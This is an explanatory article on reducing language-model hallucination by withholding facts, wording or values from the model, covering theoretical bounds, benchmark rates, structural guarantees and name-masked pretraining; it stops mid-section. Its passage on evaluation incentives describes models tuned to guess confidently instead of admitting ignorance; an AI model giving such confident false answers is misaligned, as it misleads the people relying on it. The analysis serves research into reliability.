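# Preventing hallucination by withholding information from language models: what it can and cannot guarantee

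## How language models come to invent things, and what withholding information means

Hallucination, in a language model, is plausible output that is false or that has no support in the evidence it should rest on. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may receive a court case that never took place, with a convincing name and date. Developers try to reduce hallucination with better training, instructions and checks on finished answers. Some instead build the system so that the model never has the material an invention would need, and ordinary software supplies the quotations, figures or decisions. Such designs can rule out some inventions entirely but leave others about as likely as before. Which ones they can rule out depends on how a model produces a sentence.

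### Where a model's facts come from

A language model is a program that continues text. It starts from the prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions or documents the developer has added. It computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't look up facts. "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" because training made that continuation overwhelmingly probable. When training hasn't made any continuation much more probable than the others, as with the birthday of an obscure person, the same process still produces a date.

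The facts in an answer can come from stored knowledge or from evidence. Stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, consists of facts that the model learned in training and can produce without being shown them. Evidence consists of the documents, records or tool results that a system allows an answer to be based on.

Researchers measure hallucination against different standards, and their figures are hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count plausible falsehoods, so their standard is truth. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, check whether either stored knowledge or the documents in the prompt support the output. Vectara's public leaderboard, which the company has run since 2023 and describes in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, uses a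 third standard, faithfulness to the supplied documents alone. A model that accurately repeats a false document passes a test of faithfulness but fails a test of truth, and the reverse happens when it adds a true detail that the document lacks.

The "RAG" in that title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual way of supplying evidence. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, commonly by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages that match it most closely, copies them into the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The model can then use facts that its training never covered, and the reader can check the answer against a source. But the model still words every sentence, and it can still draw on its stored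 knowledge because retrieval only adds information.

### Why training produces plausible falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

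Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text until its probabilities resemble those of the text. Suppose, generously, that the text contains no errors at all. Falsehoods still follow, and the proof works by comparing two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting given statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that generates can also sort. Take a statement, read off the probability that the model assigns to it, and label it valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore generate badly too. In symbols:

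e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here e is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The sorting error, m, is the share of statements mislabelled in an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small.

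For example, suppose people write about the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training text covers only 80 of them. A model learns those 80 perfectly. For each of the other 20, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which leaves each of those claims just under the threshold. The sort then rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the mix, so m is 10%. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero. By the inequality, the error rate must be at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model is wrong 364 times in 365 when it gives a date for one of the missing 20.

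Nobody can list the facts that are missing from real training text. But by a standard statistical rule, the Good-Turing estimate, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The best-known form of the result follows from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn from other examples, so learning other people's birthdays doesn't help.

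A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does one that only repeats statements from an error-free collection. The theorem excludes both because they are useless as models of language, but either can serve as part of a larger system. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Designs that withhold information give up some of that range, in places the developer chooses, to avoid invalid statements there.

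After pretraining, developers refine the model, often specifically to reduce hallucination, yet the problem persists. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are evaluated. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer scores zero. So of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that declines when it lacks the answer, and developers who tune for benchmark rankings will favour guessing.

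This half of the account is an argument about incentives, and no theorem supports it. Still, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently, reached the same diagnosis when it launched a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. On the benchmark's difficult questions, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

### How often current models invent answers

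Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to above 90%, mostly because the tests differ. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family, without searching the web, gets down to around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. Rates are much higher on harder questions.

The firm's benchmark is the most informative source on stored knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer without tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number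 of responses not graded correct. It measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, is 46, so it must answer about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon but also over four times as many false ones.

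Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is a little harsh in treating the top score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recall. Most of Carbon's shortfall consists of questions that it declined or answered only in part. The firm also deliberately made the question set hard by removing questions that had become too easy for models, so none of these rates reflects everyday use.

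A model's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on the test. In September 2026, two organisations measured the same two models and got very different rates. On the older version of its benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal test put them at 12.2% and 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed its figures to 9.4% and 2% around the launch and then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that the accompanying technical document barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. Both tests show a large improvement, but outsiders have no way to reconcile the rates.

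Fan and colleagues tested what happens when a model can consult sources, which none of the work above does. They used 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions, and every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge split the answers into separate claims, fetched the cited works in full where it could, and checked that each work existed as cited and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

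These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The kind of mistake that remained despite web search is more informative than the error rate. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the model had invented this description of a real source.

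### What withholding information means

Withholding information, or structural starvation, means building a system so that the model lacks the facts, wording or values that a fabrication would need. A fabrication is content that comes from no permitted source, such as an invented quotation, figure or court case. Error is a broader term for any wrong answer, including one made entirely from genuine material.

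Withholding information differs from telling a model not to invent things. An instruction is more text in the prompt, so it shifts the probabilities of the next token, often usefully, but leaves every token possible. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates despite an explicit instruction to give the birthday only if it knew it.

Withholding information also differs from looking for inventions afterwards. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort existing methods into detection, which finds hallucinations after they occur, mitigation, which repairs the output, and prevention, which changes the data or the training so that fewer occur. Withholding information is closest to prevention, though much of it takes place in the software around a finished model, which their definition leaves out. Detectors also make mistakes. The judge that Fan and colleagues built had access to full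 sources, but on a sample of about 120 claims, roughly one in eight of its verdicts about content still differed from those of human annotators.

A withholding design aims for a structural guarantee, a property that follows from how the software is built, whatever the model does. Suppose an answer has a place for a quotation that only the software can fill, and the software can only copy quotations from a file. Then the model cannot put an invented quotation there. Quotations are the protected item here, the kind of content that only software may insert. The guarantee does not cover the free text, the part of the answer that the model words itself, where it can still invent things.

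Developers can withhold four things from a language model. For example, an investor might ask a company's AI assistant how much sales grew last year and what the chief executive said about it.

The most radical option is to keep facts out of the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A developer trains the model to handle language while absorbing few facts about companies, and keeps those facts in a database that the model must consult. This would be a strange remedy on its own, because Kalai and colleagues expect a model to make up the facts that were missing from its training. The model also needs a reliable way to consult the database, and it must abstain (decline to answer, or say that the evidence is insufficient) when the database doesn't have the answer.

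The task of reproducing a source's wording is easier to withhold from the model. For example, the model receives numbered passages from a chief executive's speech and can return only a number. The software then prints that passage letter for letter. The model might still choose an irrelevant passage, but it cannot make up or alter the executive's words.

For values and calculations, the model writes a sentence with a gap and names the records needed to fill it. For example, the software reads sales of $400 million and $430 million from the accounts, calculates growth of 7.5%, and inserts that figure, so the model does not need to see either amount.

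Finally, a developer can stop a model from releasing unchecked text. The model may have every fact in front of it and write a complete draft, but the draft must pass a release check before a user sees it. If the draft gives growth as 8.5% and the software finds no such figure in the accounts or in its own calculation, it blocks the answer. The guarantee depends on the type of check. Software that compares figures or quotations character by character will stop every one that lacks a match. If another model judges the draft instead, the check is a detector and will make some errors.

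## Why preventing invented content does not prevent mistakes

A withholding design can guarantee where certain parts of an answer came from, but not that the answer is right. Suppose a developer wants to protect quotations and keeps the permitted ones in a store. If only the software can place quotations in the output, and it takes them only from the store, then every quotation a user sees comes from the store.

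### The guarantee and its conditions

Every quotation in the output belongs to S, because the free text cannot contain quotations and the software fills the remaining places from S. The same proof works for calculated values if S also includes the results of the permitted calculations.

The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds for a weak model and even for one that a malicious user has tricked. It does assume that the free text cannot contain a protected item, which is hard to ensure. Software can reject any draft with quotation marks in its free text, but the model can still write that the chief executive promised to double sales by spring, and readers will take that as a report of her words. Similarly, a filter that rejects digits still allows "nearly doubled". A developer can define the protected item narrowly, as a string between quotation marks or a run of digits, and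 accept that the filter will miss close equivalents. The alternative is to drop free text and build the output from stored items and fixed labels.

Readers must also be able to tell what the software inserted from what the model wrote. The proof would still hold without this, but the guarantee would be of little use. If a page prints genuine quotations and the model's paraphrases in the same type, a reader may mistake a paraphrase for the executive's own words. Putting the quotations in a shaded box that only the software can draw solves this problem.

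The guarantee also doesn't cover inventions already in the store. If a hospital files model-written summaries among its patients' records and later uses those records as S, the system can return an old invention as a genuine extract. Even if S contains no inventions, a quotation from it may be a poor answer. A program that ignored the question and printed a random quotation from S would still satisfy the guarantee.

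### Supported answers and true answers

Users want an answer that is supported, meaning that it follows from the evidence, but ultimately they want one that is true. An answer can have either property without the other, as Karpowicz (2025) shows with two examples in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*.

In one of them, a user asks for the capital of Australia. The system has retrieved documents about the country's population and largest cities, and they mention nothing about its government. The model answers "Canberra". That is correct, but it came from stored knowledge and the documents give no basis for it. In the other, a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest has the full support of its evidence and is wrong by about 30 degrees. Adding two simple cases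 to Karpowicz's completes the set:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Australia has over 25 million people", from a document that gives the population | "Water boils at 100°C on Everest", from the mistaken document |
| **Unsupported** | "The capital is Canberra", from documents that don't mention it | "The capital is Sydney", from the same documents |

A system that requires answers to be supported by the evidence will block both answers in the bottom row, including the correct one, "Canberra". Blocking it can still be justified, because the model went beyond its evidence to produce it, and the same behaviour produces "Sydney" when the model's stored knowledge is wrong. The requirement does not block the Everest answer, because the error there is in the evidence.

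The structural guarantee ensures that the items in an answer are real, but not that the evidence supports the answer's claims. A model can attach a real item to a claim that the evidence doesn't support, just as a lawyer's brief can cite a real case for something the court never held.

### What it takes to certify support

Karpowicz, who works at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, also proved a theorem about what a program needs in order to check support. It starts from the evidence, E, that an operator has authorised, and a set of permitted reasoning steps. Apply the steps to the evidence, then to the results, and keep going. Everything that this process can ever reach is the closure of the evidence, written E\*. If K(r) is the set of claims in a response r, the response is supported when

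K(r) ⊆ E\*

that is, when every claim in it belongs to the closure. In the earlier example of a company's accounts, if the evidence is two years' sales and the only permitted step is to calculate growth, the closure contains the growth figure of 7.5%. It does not contain the claim that new customers caused the growth.

Whether a response is supported depends only on its claims and the closure, which is the set of claims that the permitted steps can derive from the evidence. Checking support therefore doesn't require knowing which claims are true. A program can check a response claim by claim if the response makes finitely many claims and some procedure can decide whether any given claim is in the closure. If copying is the only permitted step, the closure is just the evidence, and the program only has to look up each claim. If the permitted steps include everything that counts as a proof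 in ordinary arithmetic, no procedure can decide this for every claim.

A checker that must work for every possible response needs, in effect, access to the whole closure. If it were given responses that each make a single claim, its verdicts together would show exactly which claims belong to the closure, so that information must already be in the checker or in whatever it consults. Karpowicz notes that this need not hold when the checker faces a restricted range of responses, and withholding designs rely on such a restriction. If a model can return only a passage number, the software needs a list of the passage numbers that exist but no information about what the passages imply.

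The same theorem explains why no such check can certify truth. Suppose two hospitals have identical records, but in one of them a nurse put the wrong patient's label on a blood sample. A claim about that patient's result is true in one hospital and false in the other, yet a checker that reads only the claim and the records must return the same verdict in both. Only new evidence, such as a second blood test, can distinguish the two cases.

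In practice, the hard part may be dividing the response into separate claims, which Karpowicz assumes has been done before the theorem applies. That assumption is realistic when the response is a passage number or a figure in a labelled box. For free text, developers usually use another language model to work out what a paragraph claims.

### The world, the view and the policy

Whether a claim is supported and whether it is true are separate questions, so it is unclear which failures should count as hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions share a structure and differ in how they fill in three parts. The reference world is whatever settles the facts, such as a source document, a database or the real world. The view is the portion of that world the model can observe. The conflict policy determines which source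 takes precedence when sources disagree. Together, the reference world and the policy determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

In their opening example, whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the choice of reference world. A passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, which it contradicts, but correct if the reference world is the real one.

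The Everest answer, by contrast, is a hallucination when judged against the real world but not when judged against the mistaken document. The Canberra answer isn't a hallucination under this definition in either case, because it is true in the real world and unknown when judged against documents that don't mention a capital. Liu and colleagues apply the "unknown" label even to pure inventions. In another of their examples, a model asked about Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, makes up a population of two million, which they class as unknown because no document settles it. A model could therefore have a low hallucination rate under this definition and still fabricate often.

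The scheme still helps explain what withholding does. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that change the information available to a model, such as better retrieval, change only the view. Withholding narrows the view that retrieval widens. Hiding a wording or a figure affects which claims the model can make, but it leaves the reference world and the conflict policy unchanged, so it cannot make a false claim true. A release check works differently, and Liu and colleagues classify external verifiers separately, among methods that change how a system judges or expresses truth.

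Liu and colleagues point out that a model given exactly the right documents may still misread them or fail to resolve a conflict between them, and that retrieval doesn't help with a question whose answer the model has to infer. Withholding information can also cause mistakes. For example, a model given test results without their dates cannot determine which is the most recent.

### A genuine number in the wrong place

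Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop working properly. Suppose a patient's record shows creatinine at 1.1 milligrams per decilitre on 3 March and 2.4 on 9 March. A doctor asks an assistant for the latest result. Under the assistant's strict withholding design, the model can return only an entry number, and the software prints that entry's value beside a fixed label. The model returns the entry number for 3 March, and the screen shows "Latest creatinine: 1.1".

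Every condition of the guarantee holds. The number came from the record, the software copied it correctly, and the output contains no free text in which the model could have invented anything. But the doctor sees an unremarkable result for a patient whose creatinine has more than doubled in six days.

The record shows that creatinine was 1.1 on 3 March, but it also contains a later result, so the screen is wrong to show the doctor 1.1 as the latest. The software prints the label "latest" beside whichever entry the model picks. The label and the value are both legitimate, but the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in how they are combined.

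In the terms set out earlier, this is an error but not a fabrication. It is less clear whether it is a hallucination. It is one by the formal definition of Liu and colleagues, because the record makes a visible claim false. But they also want to reserve the word for mistaken beliefs about the world and to treat a bad choice made with correct beliefs as a planning error. On that reading, this is a hallucination only if the model misjudged the dates, not if it had them right and still returned the wrong number. The screen looks the same in both cases, and the distinction hardly matters to the doctor.

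The software could simply print the date beside the value, so that the doctor has a chance to notice the problem. A better design would have the model generate a query for "the latest creatinine result" and the software sort the entries by date. The structural guarantee would then also cover that the value is the most recent one in the record. The model could still misinterpret the question, and the record might lack a test that another hospital ran that morning.

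### Total error with no fabrication

Small failure rates at separate steps add up. Take a system that never fabricates anything, with some invented rates. For 3% of questions the software fetches the wrong record, perhaps that of another patient with the same name. For 5% the model selects the wrong entry. For 2% it misreads what it has selected, for example by describing a rise as a fall. If these failures are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the share of correct answers is

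0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.903

so about 9.7% of answers are wrong, with zero fabrication. Independence is a convenient assumption and often a doubtful one, since a confusing record may well cause several kinds of failure at once. Without it, the total could be anywhere from 5%, if all the failures fall on the same questions, to 10%, if they never coincide.

Preventing fabrication would still be worthwhile. If the same system also invented something in 4% of its answers, independently of its other errors, 13.3% of its answers would be wrong, so withholding information would remove a little over a quarter of the mistakes. But the remaining errors matter more in longer documents. A discharge summary with ten values, each with an independent 9.7% chance of being wrong, would be free of mistakes only about 36% of the time.

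The mistakes that remain may also be harder to catch. Anyone can expose an invented court case by searching for it and finding nothing, but a search for the creatinine value of 1.1 finds it in the patient's record, so the search doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A design can rule out fabrication entirely, even though several papers present proofs that hallucination is inevitable. The proofs are sound, but whether they apply here depends on their assumptions.

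The best-known argument comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a ground truth, a function that fixes the correct answer to every question. Using a diagonal argument, they list all possible programs, assign each one its own question, and define the correct answer to that question as something other than what the program outputs. Every program is then wrong at least once, and since language models are programs, each of them must hallucinate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version in which a single ground truth makes every program wrong on infinitely many questions.

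This ground truth is deliberately built from answers the programs fail to output, and there is no reason to think that facts about court cases or blood tests behave like that. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which must include most of the hallucinations people complain about. The stronger version of the result also has to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, because the list of programs includes one that always abstains, and the ground truth must differ from that program's reply on infinitely many questions.

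The theorem is a poor argument for giving models external aids such as retrieval, although such aids are often a good idea. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents the theorem as a reason models need these aids, since they cannot fully correct themselves. But a language model connected to a fixed database is still a program, so it is also on the list, and the strong version of the theorem applies to it as it does to the model alone.

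Suzuki and colleagues also show that being wrong on infinitely many questions need not matter. Suppose users ask one question half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth, and so on for ever. A system that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users meet a failure about once in a million attempts. They then prove that, whatever the ground truth, enough training data can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. The proof assumes that those answers are all acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and they don't suggest that anyone build the program. They establish that real hallucinations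 must come from the data or the algorithms, since the diagonal argument cannot explain them.

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a simple machine made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is correct and abstention doesn't count as an error, this machine never hallucinates. The diagonal argument doesn't contradict this, because "I don't know" can be a wrong answer under the ground truth it constructs.

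The machine also doesn't conflict with the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for pretrained models. That bound implies that a language model that never errs must have a large δ, the mismatch in probabilities that pretraining keeps small. Later training doesn't have to keep δ small, and neither does a database. The later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), argues that hallucination is not an inherent deficiency of language models. It also discusses why models have been notorious for inventing references, which their bound for rare facts doesn't explain because publications tend to appear many times in training text, on web pages and in reference lists. It suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database.

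The machine is therefore a fair counterexample to the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. But it abstains on nearly every question, so it is almost useless as an assistant. Its reliability also depends on matching questions exactly. If a language model did the matching so that users could phrase questions freely, it might match a question about gold's atomic number to the entry for gold's chemical symbol. The machine would then give a genuine answer to the wrong question, as in the creatinine case.

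*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how much a system must abstain to avoid all false answers. Imamura considers systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain". A system is sound if none of its definite answers is wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every one. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so the question is how much a sound system can cover.

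In some subjects, no program can give every answer you would want. One example is a consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list. No program that always finishes with a reply can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. Such a program would give a computable way to separate the two groups, which a classical theorem of logic rules out. A program could search for a proof or a refutation and reply when it found one, but it would search forever on some statements.

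The obstacle disappears where a procedure can settle every question, as in arithmetic with only addition. Imamura adds that the existence of such a procedure does not show whether a deployed language model will follow it. Most withholding designs handle even easier cases. A patient's record, for example, is finite and software can search all of it, so no theorem prevents a system from correctly answering every question about whether the record contains a given result. If such a system abstains too often, the cause is its engineering or the evidence available to it.

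Karpowicz also has an impossibility theorem, of a different kind, which treats the components inside a model as bidders in an auction, each holding part of the relevant knowledge. Ideally, all the components would contribute and report their knowledge truthfully, and the combined answer would be the best their knowledge allows, with no more confidence than they supplied together. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the reports can achieve all of this when all the components share some relevant fact and compete to assert it.

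A second version of the theorem covers components that output probabilities. Suppose two components give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. A standard penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. The components' penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the combined forecast's penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz treats the gap of 0.51 as confidence that the components did not supply, and it is positive whenever they give the correct word different probabilities.

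None of this makes an answer false. In Karpowicz's worked example, a tiny model correctly completes "The quick brown" with "fox", yet a version of the gap is still present. The size of that version depends on how one divides the model into components, although the output stays the same. Karpowicz says explicitly that the gap doesn't measure whether evidence supports an answer or whether the answer is true. "Hallucination" in this theorem means excess confidence, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of false statements.

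Karpowicz's analysis of a practical design is more relevant to withholding. The system first retrieves passages and shows them to the user word for word. It may miss relevant passages, but no language model has written anything at this stage. A model then combines the passages into a summary. This brings back the usual risks, because the model can introduce subtle misinterpretations or causal links that the passages don't contain. For the kidney patient, such a system would first show both creatinine results with their dates. The summary might then add that the rise followed a change of medication, which neither entry mentions.

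## Training models that hold few facts

A model summarizing two creatinine results may add a change of medication that the record doesn't contain, because rising creatinine and new drugs often appear together in its training text. Retrieval doesn't remove such patterns from the model. Some researchers therefore train models to absorb fewer facts, either by hiding the names that facts are attached to or by moving the facts into a database during pretraining.

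### Hiding the names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) hide names from the model during training. Most specific facts are about a particular person, place, company or work, so a model that never sees the name "Leonardo DiCaprio" cannot learn to associate it with a birthplace.

Before training, a named-entity recogniser finds the names in each document, and software replaces each one with a placeholder that gives its type and a number, such as PERSON442 or GPE861 (GPE means a country, city or state). A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what. The numbering applies only within that document, so PERSON442 may be DiCaprio in one article and a Belgian cyclist in the next. Cohen and colleagues then pretrain a model from scratch on the masked text in the usual way.

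When someone uses the model, software masks the question and the evidence by the same method and keeps a list of which placeholder stands for which name. The model works on the masked text, and the software puts the names back into its reply. One of their examples is a claim that the model has to check against two sentences of evidence:

| | Original | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The actor who played Jack in Titanic was born in Los Angeles. | The actor who played Jack in Titanic was born in GPE861. |
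| First piece of evidence | Jack Dawson was portrayed by Leonardo DiCaprio. | PERSON286 was portrayed by PERSON442. |
| Second piece of evidence | Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles, California. | PERSON442 was born in GPE861. |

The model correctly answered "true", while an ordinary model that saw the real names answered that there was not enough information. If the question had been where the actor was born, the first model could have returned GPE861, and the software would have printed "Los Angeles".

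The example is less impressive than it looks. The recogniser caught "Jack Dawson" in the evidence but missed "Jack" and "Titanic" in the claim, so nothing in the masked text connects PERSON286 with Jack. "Not enough information" would have been a better answer from that text. The model's answer was right because it treated the evidence as being about the same character.

Masking can also remove information that a question needs. In another example, the recogniser treated "microwave" as a product name, so the question became whether a PRODUCT195 would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The model answered no, which is correct, but nobody could work that out without knowing what a PRODUCT195 is.

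The placeholders provide a small structural guarantee that every restored name occurs in the question or the evidence, because software restores a name only by finding its placeholder in the list it made from those texts. The guarantee doesn't cover names that the model spells out itself because they appeared unmasked in its training data. Like any structural guarantee, it doesn't depend on which model is used, so the special pretraining adds no further guarantee. The pretraining does leave the model with less to recall, but only experiments can show how much less.

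### What the masked models could and could not do

For each knowledgeless model, Cohen and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the same architecture and settings on the same text, but with the names left in. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on sample questions from each test.

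Without evidence, the ordinary models got between 12.5% and 40.3% of the items right on LAMA, a test of factual recall, while the knowledgeless ones got between 0.7% and 3.9%. Masking names in the questions doesn't seem to explain the low scores, even though nobody can say where PERSON74 was born. Cohen and colleagues report the same average recall, 2.9% over two tests, for a model that received the real names, so most of the facts seem to be missing from its weights.

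Masking names lowers recall more than masking random words does. Masking half of the names that the recogniser found reduced average recall from 34.1% to 20.9%, and masking three quarters reduced it to 9.0%. Masking random words at a matching rate reduced it to 28.7%.

The next experiment measured how well such a model reads. A keyword search fetched five Wikipedia passages for each item in three tests: Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google; TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions; and FEVER, a set of claims to label as true, false or lacking enough information. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens.

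| Test | Model | Score | Abstained | Unsupported answers when using a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 35.7 | 11% | 21.5% |
| | Knowledgeless | 44.9 | 19% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 52.8 | 10% | 18.7% |
| | Knowledgeless | 63.4 | 17% | 11.4% |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 79.6 | 13% | 14.9% |
| | Knowledgeless | 84.2 | 20% | 8.6% |

The knowledgeless model scored higher on every test while abstaining more. If abstentions score zero, as they normally would, it averaged about 55 on the Natural Questions items it answered, against 40 for its twin. So it seems to have been better both at reading the passages and at selecting which questions to skip.

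The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the model decided whether to search, then had to answer from the passages it found or abstain. The knowledgeless model gave around 40% fewer unsupported answers on each test, but it still gave them to 13.2% of the questions in Natural Questions.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with a model that recalls almost nothing. On TriviaQA, the knowledgeless model searched 49% of the time but scored 61.7. Even if every search led to a perfect answer, nearly 13 points must have come from questions it answered without searching. Fine-tuning on TriviaQA's training questions may have taught it some answers, but Cohen and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

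They also report that when the search missed the right passage, the ordinary model scored 54.3 and the knowledgeless one 62.7, compared with 86.1 and 89.4 when the search found it. An appendix gives a similar gap, 61.2 against 68.9. They don't name the test, but it is almost certainly FEVER. A model's overall score has to lie between its scores with and without the right passage, and of the three tests, only FEVER has overall scores that do. That makes 62.7 less impressive, because a model choosing among three labels will often be right by chance. The knowledgeless model still beats the ordinary one, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on open questions, where there are far more possible wrong answers.

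It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from pretraining, because the ordinary model was given real names in the comparison while the knowledgeless one was given placeholders. When Cohen and colleagues gave a knowledgeless model real names, its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, so the placeholders account for some of its performance. They don't report how an ordinary model performs with placeholders, a design that would need much less compute if it worked.

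### What gets past the mask

The recogniser missed between 10% and 13% of name mentions in 50 documents that Cohen and colleagues checked by hand. They argue that the missed names are mostly rare and carry little knowledge. This may be true, but Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess about rare facts. If the recogniser misses a name a few times, the model could learn enough to start a sentence about that person but too little to finish it correctly.

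Cohen and colleagues left numbers and dates in the training text because they judged that documents would lose too much of their meaning without them. The model therefore learns what a plausible birth year or sales figure looks like, and nothing in the design stops it from inventing one.

Descriptions can also reveal facts about people without naming them. The paper's example is a sentence about where the 44th president of the world's most powerful country was born, which identifies Barack Obama. Knowledge that involves no names also remains. "Creatinine" and "medication" are ordinary words, so a knowledgeless model could still invent the change of medication in the kidney patient's summary.

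The results are also limited because each model was fine-tuned on the kind of question used to test it. The experiments therefore compare specialised readers and don't show how a knowledgeless model would behave as a general assistant given an unfamiliar type of question.

### Moving facts into a database

Limited Memory Language Models keep names but store facts elsewhere. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) introduced them under a slightly different name. The paper starts by distinguishing general knowledge, such as that people are born at a certain time and place, from specific knowledge, such as that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769. A model needs general knowledge to write sensibly, but it can look up specific facts.

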